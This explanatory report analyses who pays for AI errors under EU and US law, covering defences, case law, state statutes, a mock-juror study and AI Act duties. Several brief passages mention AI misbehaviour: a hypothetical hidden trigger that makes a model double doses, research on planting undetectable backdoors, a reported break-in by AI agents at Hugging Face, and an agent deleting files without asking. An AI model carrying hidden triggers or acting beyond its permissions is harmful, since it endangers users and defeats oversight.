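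Victims have three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. For errors that nobody notices at first, these limits allow much more time than the one-year limits in some providers' terms.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

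A software provider remains liable for defects that arise after sale from its software, its updates or a lack of necessary safety updates, as long as these are within its control. It can therefore rarely use the exemption that lets other manufacturers, such as a kettle maker, avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product was sold.

The development-risk defence looks more promising for providers. It excuses a manufacturer that proves the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024), traces it to thalidomide, a drug doctors gave to pregnant women, which caused malformations in about 4,000 babies in Germany. European lawmakers then disagreed about whether manufacturers should pay for dangers that science could not yet detect. As a compromise, the 1985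 directive included the defence but let each member state remove it.

#### Whose knowledge counts

The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The British version of the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this wording turned strict liability into negligence. The Commission lost because it had not shown that British courts would apply the wording in a way that conflicted with the directive.

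But the court also required a manufacturer using the defence to prove that even the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance or on the usual practices of its industry. The court's adviser had suggested research published in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria as an example of inaccessible knowledge. Izquierdo Grau observes that machine translation makes it harder to plead ignorance of such research today.

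An error that a deployer cannot detect, such as the memorised text in the consultancy's advertisement, can therefore count as easy to discover under the directive.

#### When the provider knows the error rate but not the errors

A provider usually knows that its model makes a certain type of error, and roughly how often, but not which answers will be wrong. Whether the provider can argue that such an error was undiscoverable depends on whether "the defect" means the model's tendency to make the error or the specific wrong answer that caused the harm.

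England's Queen's Bench Division faced the same question about infected blood in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). In that case, 114 people sought compensation for hepatitis C infections from blood and blood products. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The blood authorities argued that the defect in each of those bags could not be discovered.

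The judge, Michael Burton, disagreed. He ruled that once accessible research has revealed a danger, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so "at his own risk", even if it cannot tell which items are bad. The defence can still protect a producer when a problem first appears. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* calls the ruling the first major British decision on strict liability.

Under Burton's reasoning, the provider in the dosing example could not use the defence, because the whole industry knows that models sometimes state falsehoods. This reading is more persuasive because, if the defence applied to every error the producer could not locate, a producer could knowingly sell a product that injured one buyer in 100 and never pay damages, as long as it could not predict which buyer would be injured.

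Courts in the EU do not have to follow Burton, however. In 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence in a case about blood infected with HIV, because no test then available could have found the virus in that donation. A provider would cite that decision to argue that no test could have picked out the one wrong dose in advance.

It is also unclear how broadly a court should describe the danger. Every manufacturer knows that its products sometimes fail, so the defence would never succeed if such general knowledge could defeat it. Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that a harmless-looking string of characters makes a model double every dose it recommends. The provider would say that the trigger was a new defect that nobody could have known about. An injured patient would answer that wrong doses were a known danger and only the cause was new. The patient's argument seems stronger for an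 ordinary error like this, but weaker if the trigger made the model do something no model had done before.

A rare error can be discoverable even if ordinary testing misses it. If a fault appears in one answer in 10,000, a provider that tests 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Testing 30,000 answers raises the chance to about 95%. A large provider can run that many tests, although it also needs a reliable way to recognise wrong answers. It could not defend itself by showing that its competitors usually test only 1,000.

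Some faults may be impossible to detect with any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a fault in it that no efficient method can find.

The directive refers both to what was known when the product reached the market and to what was known while the manufacturer still controlled it. A provider controls a model for as long as it can update the model, which for an online service means as long as the service runs. If researchers publish a fault in June and it injures someone in September, the provider should not be able to rely on the fault having been unknown when the model was released in January. The article's wording leaves some room to argue otherwise, but the matching recital mentions only the period of control.

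#### A better argument for the provider

The known error rate may help a provider more when the court decides whether the product was defective. Under Burton's approach, a danger that the public knows about and accepts may not be a defect. Patients had not accepted the risk of infected blood, because doctors seldom told them about it. AI providers, by contrast, constantly tell users that their models make mistakes.

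Only some bags of blood were infected, whereas every copy of a model has the same tendency to err, so Burton would probably have called the model a standard product and compared it with similar ones on the market. A provider whose model made fewer errors than its rivals could then argue that the model was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Burton refused to consider whether the producer could have avoided the danger, but judges in two later English cases about artificial hips were more willing to do so.

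This argument is stronger for a general chatbot than for the dosing app. People may tolerate a chatbot that gets a date wrong, but they can reasonably expect much greater accuracy from a product sold to calculate doses.

#### States that remove the defence

Luxembourg and Finland removed the development risk defence under the 1985 directive, as the Queen's Bench Division noted in 2001. Other states have removed it for particular products, such as food and medicines in Spain. States that want to keep such rules must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new rules for specific categories of product, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. Medical AI would be an obvious category for such rules.

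Writing about the draft directive, Izquierdo Grau argues that the EU should abolish the defence for AI products or interpret it very narrowly, because it could leave people injured by those products without a claim. If courts follow Burton, the defence will already be narrow for familiar errors, so abolishing it would mainly help the first victims of a new kind of failure.

### Dividing the bill

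If the app firm and the model's provider are both liable, the injured user can claim the full €100,000 from either. No contract can limit or exclude that claim. The contract between the two companies can still affect how they divide the cost, because the directive leaves recourse between them to national law.

Suppose a court would split €100,000 in damages equally between the provider and the firm, but the provider's terms cap its liability to the firm at €12,000, a year's fees. If the user sues the provider, the provider pays €100,000 and recovers €50,000 from the firm. If the user sues the firm, the firm pays €100,000 and, assuming the cap is valid, recovers only €12,000 from the provider. The firm then bears €88,000 instead of €50,000 because the user chose to sue it rather than the provider. If the firm had agreed to indemnify the provider, it could bear the full €100,000 in either case.

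The directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree to waive its right of recourse against a small company whose software it uses. It has no such provision for large providers, so whether a manufacturer can make the same agreement with them depends on national law.

The victim's claim does not depend on whether a deployer could have caught the error. If a doctor used the app and should have noticed the double dose, the firm and the provider still owe the patient the full amount. National law may then allow the firm and the provider to claim a contribution from the hospital for the doctor's mistake. The patient's own carelessness can reduce the claim, for instance if the patient ignored a specific warning that the dose was dangerous.

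### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove without creating a new form of strict liability. Both companies and individuals could have used it to claim for any kind of loss that national law compensates.

One of its main provisions would have given claimants access to documentation about high-risk AI systems, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which notes that the AI Act gives such access only to the authorities. The other was a presumption of causality. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) explains that a claimant would have had to prove three things:

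- the defendant had broken a relevant EU or national law;
- its negligence was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output;
- the output, or the lack of one, had caused the damage.

A self-employed builder might lose a €50,000 contract because an AI credit-scoring system wrongly leads a bank to refuse a loan. The new product liability rules do not cover this loss because it is purely financial. Under the withdrawn proposal, the builder could have asked a court to order disclosure of how the system worked. If the provider had breached its data quality duties and this had probably affected the score, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the wrong result.

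Even then, the builder would have needed a national law that compensates such losses. French negligence law is fairly open to claims for pure economic loss, while German law is much more restrictive.

The proposal would have done little for the consultancy, whose claim against the provider would still meet the disclaimer and the liability cap.

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the Council, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each member state's rules of evidence. A business that suspects a provider of carelessness may be unable to obtain the documents that would prove it.

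### The European Parliament's debate in October 2026

The withdrawal came up again in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative and the manufacturer has to pay. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

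Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, and accused the other side of "screaming for more regulation". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had made a similar point in Dublin the week before. The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute counts Axel Voss, who belongs to Kokalari's group, among the members who see gaps in the law.

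The comparison with a phone charger supports the case for a new law less than it seems to. The EU's new product liability directive already treats an AI system that injures someone much like a charger that explodes. A company cannot use the directive to recover losses caused by an AI system, just as it could not use it if a charger burned down its warehouse.

Testing is a clearer gap, as Van Sparrentak pointed out. The directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if it has neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The debate followed a break-in that summer by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that suffers a similar break-in during a test could not claim under the directive, because it is not an individual and the system may not have reached the market. It would have to rely on other laws, such as negligence.

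Kokalari's answer does not deal with compensation. The AI Act may prevent some harm, and regulators can fine companies that break it, but the fines do not go to the victims. A better reason to wait is that courts have not yet shown how far the new product rules reach. But the Commission does not have to evaluate those rules until December 2030. Until the law changes, a business that loses money through a provider's carelessness will have to rely on its contract and on national law.

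## Product liability and shared fault in the United States

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's new directive. American product liability is mostly state law, which judges have developed through cases about cars, drugs and power tools. In November 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* noted that no US jurisdiction had enacted a strict liability rule for AI products. An injured person therefore has to persuade a court that the existing rules cover software.

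### Is an AI system a product?

Software companies have long argued that they supply a service and that product liability does not apply to services. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe this as the prevailing theory. The best-known challenge to it is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleges that he had become addicted to the chatbot app Character.AI. She sued the app's developer and Google, and both asked the court to dismiss the case.

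In May 2025 the court let almost all the claims continue. As Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* summarises the ruling, the app counts as a product when the claim is about an alleged defect in its design, but not when it is about the ideas or expression in the app. Failing to check users' ages is a design problem, but a false sentence is harder to classify. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after eating wild mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. The appeals court suggested, however, that software might count as a product if it failed to produce the result its maker designed it to produce.

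On that reasoning, an app that calculates medicine doses is probably a product, while a general chatbot's false citation probably is not. Many cases will fall in between. Hilbert (2026) points out in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that when a chatbot encourages a child's suicidal thoughts, the words themselves cause the harm, so courts lack a clear way to separate the product from the speech.

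*Garcia* is also a weak precedent. The court decided only that the claims could go ahead, and the parties settled before it reached the merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question of whether AI is a product as still open after the ruling. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope.

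Later cases have not settled the question. In February 2026 a California judge grouped a set of lawsuits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve, which allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The order only coordinates the cases. In April a federal judge refused to pause a related lawsuit over two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but that decision was about overlap with the state cases. In October OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product, in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

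A claimant can sometimes win in negligence even when product liability does not apply. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court had declined to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The evidence that a poor design was negligent is often much the same as the evidence that it was defective.

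Classifying AI as a product matters more to businesses that resell it. Under the traditional rule in many states, an injured person can hold every commercial seller of a defective product strictly liable, even a shop that sold it in a sealed box. A firm that resells an AI app could therefore be liable for a defect it had no way to find. Many states have softened this rule. Texas, for example, generally protects sellers that did not make the product, with exceptions that include cases where the seller knew of the defect or the manufacturer is insolvent. A hospital that only uses the app is not a seller, so a patient would normally have to prove that the hospital was negligent.

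### Design defects when the error rate is known

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Some states instead compare the product's safety with what an ordinary consumer would expect. The claimants in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on that test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California allows either test. If a claimant there shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

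An error rate is useful evidence under the Restatement's test, because the test doesn't require anyone to know in advance which answers will be wrong. Suppose the dosing app from the previous section gives a million doses a year in the United States, of which 100 are wrong. One wrong dose in five injures someone, at an average cost of $100,000, so the yearly harm is $2 million. Checking every dose against the maximum on the drug's label would catch 60 of the 100 errors and cost $300,000 a year. The check would prevent about $1.2 million of harm a year, so the firm would struggle to justify leaving it out.

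The claimant must also show that the alternative would have prevented this particular injury. This is easy for the label check, since anyone can see whether the dose exceeded the maximum. It is much harder for better training that would have cut errors by 40%. Without other evidence, the chance that the training would have prevented this error is only 40%, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually apply. Running the same request many times on both the old and retrained models would give better evidence, if the provider still has the old one.

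A claimant might try to avoid having to find an alternative design by calling the wrong dose a manufacturing defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does, and the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. The provider would reply that the model ran as built and that every copy makes the same kinds of error. That reply seems right for most hallucinations, but it would not help a provider that had accidentally released a damaged copy of the model.

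### Warnings about errors nobody can see

A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk. A provider that has measured its model's error rate can hardly deny that it knew of the risk. The parties are more likely to dispute what the warning should have contained and whether it would have prevented the harm.

Suppose half the dosing app's 100 wrong answers are for infants, who account for only 1% of its million doses. The app is then wrong about one infant dose in 200 and roughly one in 20,000 for everyone else. If the model's provider had found this pattern and told the app firm, the firm could have prevented half the errors by blocking infant doses, without having to recognise any individual wrong answer. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives the firm no reason to block infant doses in particular.

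If the errors were spread evenly, a more detailed warning would help less, because a nurse who knows that one answer in 10,000 is wrong still does not know which one to doubt. The patient would have to argue that the hospital, had it known the true rate, would have rejected the app or added a check to every dose. Under the Restatement, a manufacturer also cannot rely on a warning where it could reasonably have designed the danger out.

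VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, note that AI companies' public warnings could become evidence that the companies foresaw harm, and expect company lawyers to discourage such candour. Companies will answer that they warned people and worked to reduce the danger. But a speech about the dangers of advanced AI contains nothing useful about infant doses, so in an ordinary case it is weak evidence for either side, and internal test results would matter much more.

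A duty to warn about a product's faults also differs from a duty to warn about its user. In the Florida State University litigation, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### When responsibility passes to the business in the middle

American courts have several doctrines for cases in which another business stands between the supplier and the person harmed. Courts developed them for physical goods and medicines, and each depends on an assumption about what that business knows or can do.

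#### Component parts

The maker of a sound component is generally not liable just because another company built it into a dangerous product. A company that sells screws cannot inspect every machine that contains them, but each machine's manufacturer can inspect its own. The component maker is liable if the component itself was defective. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective.

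This reasoning fails if the fault was already in the model and the app firm could not have found it, because it depends on the assembler being better able to see the danger. The doctrine still makes sense when the firm created the danger, for instance by removing the question about the patient's weight. A provider of a general-purpose model will argue that its model is like a raw material, sound in itself but unsuitable for calculating doses without further safeguards. That argument is fairly strong if the provider sold only standard access, but weak if its engineers helped to build the app.

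Google faced a claim of this kind in *Garcia*. The plaintiff alleged that Character.AI's founders developed the app's technology while they were engineers at Google, and that Google later gave their company access to its cloud infrastructure. The court found that these allegations supported the theory that Google "substantially participated in integrating its models into Character A.I.", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

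#### Sophisticated users

A supplier need not warn trained users about a danger that people with their training know or should know. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), an air-conditioning technician blamed a lung disease on a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets hot. The California Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer because technicians could reasonably be expected to know about the gas. In 2016 the same court held that a supplier who relies on a knowledgeable buyer to warn others must show that this reliance was reasonable.

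A technician who knows about the gas can avoid heating the refrigerant, and a law firm that knows about invented citations can look them up. But a deployer who knows that models sometimes write insecure code still cannot find a flaw that no reviewer or tool can recognise. The doctrine therefore applies to general risks that the deployer can manage, sometimes just by not using AI for the task. It does not apply if the provider knows of a specific weakness that even a trained user would not know about, such as the errors in infant doses. Because the doctrine is a defence to failure-to-warn claims, the claimant may still be able to argue that the design was defective.

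#### Learned intermediaries

A manufacturer of prescription drugs usually has to warn the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor can weigh the drug's risks against the patient's needs and decide what to tell the patient. If the warning to the doctor is inadequate, the manufacturer can be liable.

This doctrine works better than the others when errors cannot be detected, because doctors have never been able to tell which patient will suffer a rare side effect. They only need to know roughly how common the side effect is and who is most at risk. A provider that gave doctors similar figures for a diagnostic tool could reasonably argue that relying on it was the doctors' decision.

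The comparison between AI models and drugs has limits. A model's confident but wrong diagnosis can affect the doctor's reasoning, which a drug does not normally do. A model may also change every few months, so doctors may lack the kind of evidence about its failures that clinical trials and reports on thousands of patients give them about a drug's side effects. The learned intermediary doctrine is largely confined to medicine, so a company that provides an AI model to a consultancy could not count on it. When patients use a health app by themselves, there is no doctor between them and the model.

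#### Economic loss

The economic loss rule keeps many purely financial losses out of product liability. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that chartered oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' faulty turbines for repair costs and lost income. The US Supreme Court held that when a product damages only itself, the claim falls under contract law, because businesses can negotiate over that risk and insure against it. The court was applying maritime law, but most states have a similar rule.

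Even if the model counted as a product, the consultancy could not use product liability to recover its $40,000 refund, which leaves it with the capped claim under its contract. The economic loss rule would be less of an obstacle if an AI agent destroyed something other than the product itself, but it is uncertain whether deleted files count as "other property".

To make a sensible bargain, a buyer needs a rough idea of how often errors occur and what they might cost, but it does not need to spot each one. If only the provider knows the error rate, the buyer cannot price the risk, and the usual reason for leaving the loss to contract is much weaker. Courts are still likely to apply the economic loss rule. A provider that lied about its error rate could face a separate fraud claim, which some states allow despite the rule.

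### Suing the supplier directly

A person who has no contract with an AI supplier may be able to sue it under another branch of law, such as anti-discrimination law. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and every application failed. He sued Workday rather than the employers, and alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

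In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and the complaint alleged that employers had handed Workday the traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. The court distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort candidates. In 2025 it provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

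*Mobley v. Workday* shows why a direct claim against the vendor can be useful when deployers cannot see an error. An employer sees the applicants the tool recommends and may never look at the rest. Even an employer that checked its own rejections might have too few to reveal a pattern, but Workday could compare results across many employers. The court has not found that Workday discriminated. Hilbert describes the company as "held liable", but *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes the 2024 decision as allowing a claim to proceed.

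### Statutes that divide responsibility

#### Colorado's 2026 law

Colorado's first AI law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In May 2026, weeks before it took effect, the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and healthcare.

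Colorado's new law does not create a new right to sue. If someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, the court must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

Suppose a recruitment tool unfairly rejects an older applicant, who wins $100,000, and the court assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the employer. If each pays only its own share, the developer owes $70,000. A contract term requiring the employer to reimburse that $70,000 would generally be void. Voiding such terms is a major change, since customers often promise by contract to cover claims against the provider. The parties can still buy insurance for such claims.

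Developers must also tell deployers about a tool's "known limitations" and explain how to monitor it. The law does not specify how much weight a court should give to an error that the employer could not detect. But if the developer knew that its tool gave older applicants lower scores and did not disclose it, the employer would have a strong argument for a smaller share of the fault. If neither knew, the court might consider which of them could more easily have tested for the problem.

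A provider of a general-purpose chatbot can largely avoid these rules, because the law excludes a chatbot if its usage policy forbids such decisions and nobody markets or configures it for them. An employer that ignored the policy and used the chatbot to rank applicants would probably bear the fault alone.

The law may not start on time or survive unchanged. The Attorney General, who published draft rules for comment in August, must first finish the detailed rules, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. A pending challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even the narrower version, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law But the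 FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains.

#### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, neither its provider nor the business that deployed it can avoid liability by saying that the agent acted on its own.

AB 316 still allows other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A deployer can still argue that it took reasonable care and could not have found the error, and that the provider was mostly at fault. The law therefore removes a bad excuse but does not determine who should pay for an undetectable failure.

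#### The federal AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and broken express promises. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally used it contrary to its intended purpose. The bill also targets contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

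An ordinary deployer that used the system as intended and missed a hidden error would therefore be better off under the bill than under many current contracts. But the bill has not become law, and unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How mock jurors divide the fault

In many American civil cases, a jury decides how to divide fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested how people do this when an AI system is involved. The researchers recruited 199 US residents online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave each two of four invented cases, all involving a $100,000 loss. In each case, the company both developed the AI and offered it to the public. The study calls this company the deployer, but this report calls it a provider.

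| Case | What happened | Responses that blamed the AI itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan shared cloned recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one to trick the influencer's husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI's advice to see a doctor, and a friend's added suggestion to fast damaged his kidneys | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an unpublished novel, and the AI later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
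| Data loss | An AI agent deleted a neighbour's business files from a shared server without asking | 37.1% |

Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three.

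One participant assigned 10% of the fault to the author whose manuscript was leaked, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the participant assigned 25% to the author, 30% to the company and 45% to the editor. Under the common rule that reduces a victim's compensation by their own share of fault, the author of a manuscript whose leak caused a $100,000 loss could then recover at most $75,000 instead of $90,000. If the editor had no money and each defendant had to pay only its own share, the author would receive $30,000. If the company had instead absorbed the AI's 15% on top of its original 40%, the author would have received $55,000 from it.

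The researchers call this "blame leakage". If the company should have absorbed all of the AI's fault, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73%). That assumption is debatable, because someone who simply scales up the other three shares in proportion will also move some fault to the victim and the user. Measured against proportional scaling, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 responses (27%), which is better evidence that people shifted blame towards the victim or user.

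Some participants in the study also learned about rules under which a small change in fault greatly changes payment. In some states, a victim who is 50% at fault receives nothing. Few participants changed their answers enough to cross such a threshold (10 of 258 responses, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned only about gradual rules). One participant reduced a victim's share of fault from 50% to 49% but gave essentially the same reasons as before.

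The researchers propose joint and several liability for companies and users that are careless with generative AI, so that a victim could collect the full compensation from either. In the manuscript example, the author could recover $75,000 from the company even if the editor had no money. The rule would not restore the $15,000 lost when the author's share of the fault rose.

None of the cases directly tested an error that the user could not have detected, but participants also said whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so with reasonable effort. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more of these features received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. This suggests that jurors would be more lenient towards a deployer if they believed it could not have found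 the error.

Real verdicts could differ considerably from the study's results. Participants read a one-paragraph story and short statements about who could have prevented the harm. In a trial, lawyers and experts would contest those statements, and jurors would discuss the evidence before reaching a joint decision. Real juries also include people without degrees, and their verdict forms never list the AI as a possible wrongdoer. Every participant saw that option first, so the study cannot show how they would have divided fault if they had never seen it.

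Some of these cases might also never reach a jury. Three of the four involve financial losses without physical injury, and a judge might dismiss some claims under the economic loss rule or because the company owed the victim no duty. Others would settle, as *Garcia* did.

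## Duties along the supply chain under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives providers and deployers duties to carry out before harm occurs, whereas American judges and juries usually decide who was at fault afterwards. Authorities can fine those that fail in these duties. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025). Most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems carry the same maximum. None of this money goes to victims, who must still rely on other laws for compensation.

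The Act matters to victims' claims partly because it sets what each company in the supply chain must tell the next. A deployer can look for a weakness that its provider has told it about.

The strictest duties cover high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring and credit, and systems that perform a safety function in a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Act also covers American and British companies if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use their systems' output.

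### Which duties already apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that companies will follow.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers, and most transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes |
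| 2 August 2027 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules on high-risk AI in regulated products |

High-risk systems already in service on the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without being subject to the new rules, and would have a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that reduced errors. Mayer Brown considers it unclear whether public authorities benefit from the delay.

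### From the model's provider to the firm that builds on it

Suppose a software firm builds a tool on a large provider's general-purpose model to score and rank job applicants, and a retailer buys the tool to fill jobs in its shops. Under the Act, the software firm is the tool's provider and the retailer is its deployer.

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires the model's provider to prepare two sets of documents. The fuller set describes how the provider trained and tested the model and includes the results of its evaluations, but only the authorities can ask for it. The second set must give firms that build on the model "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must supply this second set without being asked.

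*Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set, including the model's intended tasks, usage policy, size, licence, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not mention error rates or evaluation results. A provider could complete every item and still leave the software firm unaware that the model tends to mark down people who have taken a career break. The firm could reply that the list is only a minimum and that the duty to explain limitations goes further. This seems the better reading, but the provider is allowed to withhold trade secrets, which gives it some room to refuse.

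A firm that does not get the information can complain to the Commission using the form in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint may lead to an investigation or a fine.

Providers of free, open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission says that a model licensed only for non-commercial use does not qualify for this exemption, and that the public information about an exempt model must cover at least its capabilities and limitations. If the software firm builds on an open model, it can run as many tests as it likes, but it must work out for itself what to test.

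### From the software firm to the retailer

From December 2027, the software firm must give the retailer instructions for use. Under *Article 13*, these must include the tool's expected accuracy, the known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and the measures a person should take to oversee the tool. *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout its life. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate for a hiring tool.

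A single accuracy figure can hide a serious problem, as with the dosing app's errors in infant doses. Suppose the tool gives wrong results for 23% of applicants who have taken a career break and 3% of everyone else. If one applicant in ten has taken a break, the overall error rate is 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5%. A retailer with 200 applicants should expect about ten wrong results, nearly half of them among the 20 people who have taken career breaks.

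The instructions must include the tool's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The software firm might have tested for differences by age and sex without considering career breaks. If it had found and disclosed the pattern, a manager could have read all 20 of those applications in a little over three hours, at ten minutes each.

### What the retailer must do with the information

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the retailer's duties as deployer. The retailer must follow the instructions, monitor the tool and put someone with the necessary competence, training and authority in charge of overseeing it. It must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide on their applications.

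If the retailer has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the software firm and the authorities. Unlawful discrimination could also count as a "serious incident", because the Act's definition covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

These duties depend on someone noticing a problem. The retailer, like the employers that use Workday's software, may never look at the applicants its tool ranks low. Reed and colleagues also warn that people may come to approve an AI system's suggestions without using their own judgment.

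Checking a random sample of all the results would help, though perhaps not much. If the manager rechecks ten of the 200 results, there is a 59% chance of missing all ten errors, by the spot-check formula given earlier. Even a manager who found one would have little reason to connect it with career breaks.

Like Workday, the software firm is better placed to find such a pattern because it could compare results across its customers. With 50 retailers of the same size, it would have 1,000 applicants with career breaks to study instead of 20. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review experience from customers' use of them. The Omnibus also lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or disability, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But the firm needs access to its customers' results, and a retailer can report only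 the problems it has noticed.

### What the retailer still cannot learn

| What the retailer may want to know | What the Act offers |
|---|---|
| How often the tool is wrong | The accuracy that the software firm declares |
| Whether it is worse for people with career breaks | Nothing, unless the software firm knows and includes it |
| How the underlying model performed in its provider's tests | No right to see the results |
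| Whether the model's provider has changed the model | No direct notice, so the retailer relies on the software firm |
| Which applicants the tool wrongly rejected | Logs that may help someone recheck the results |

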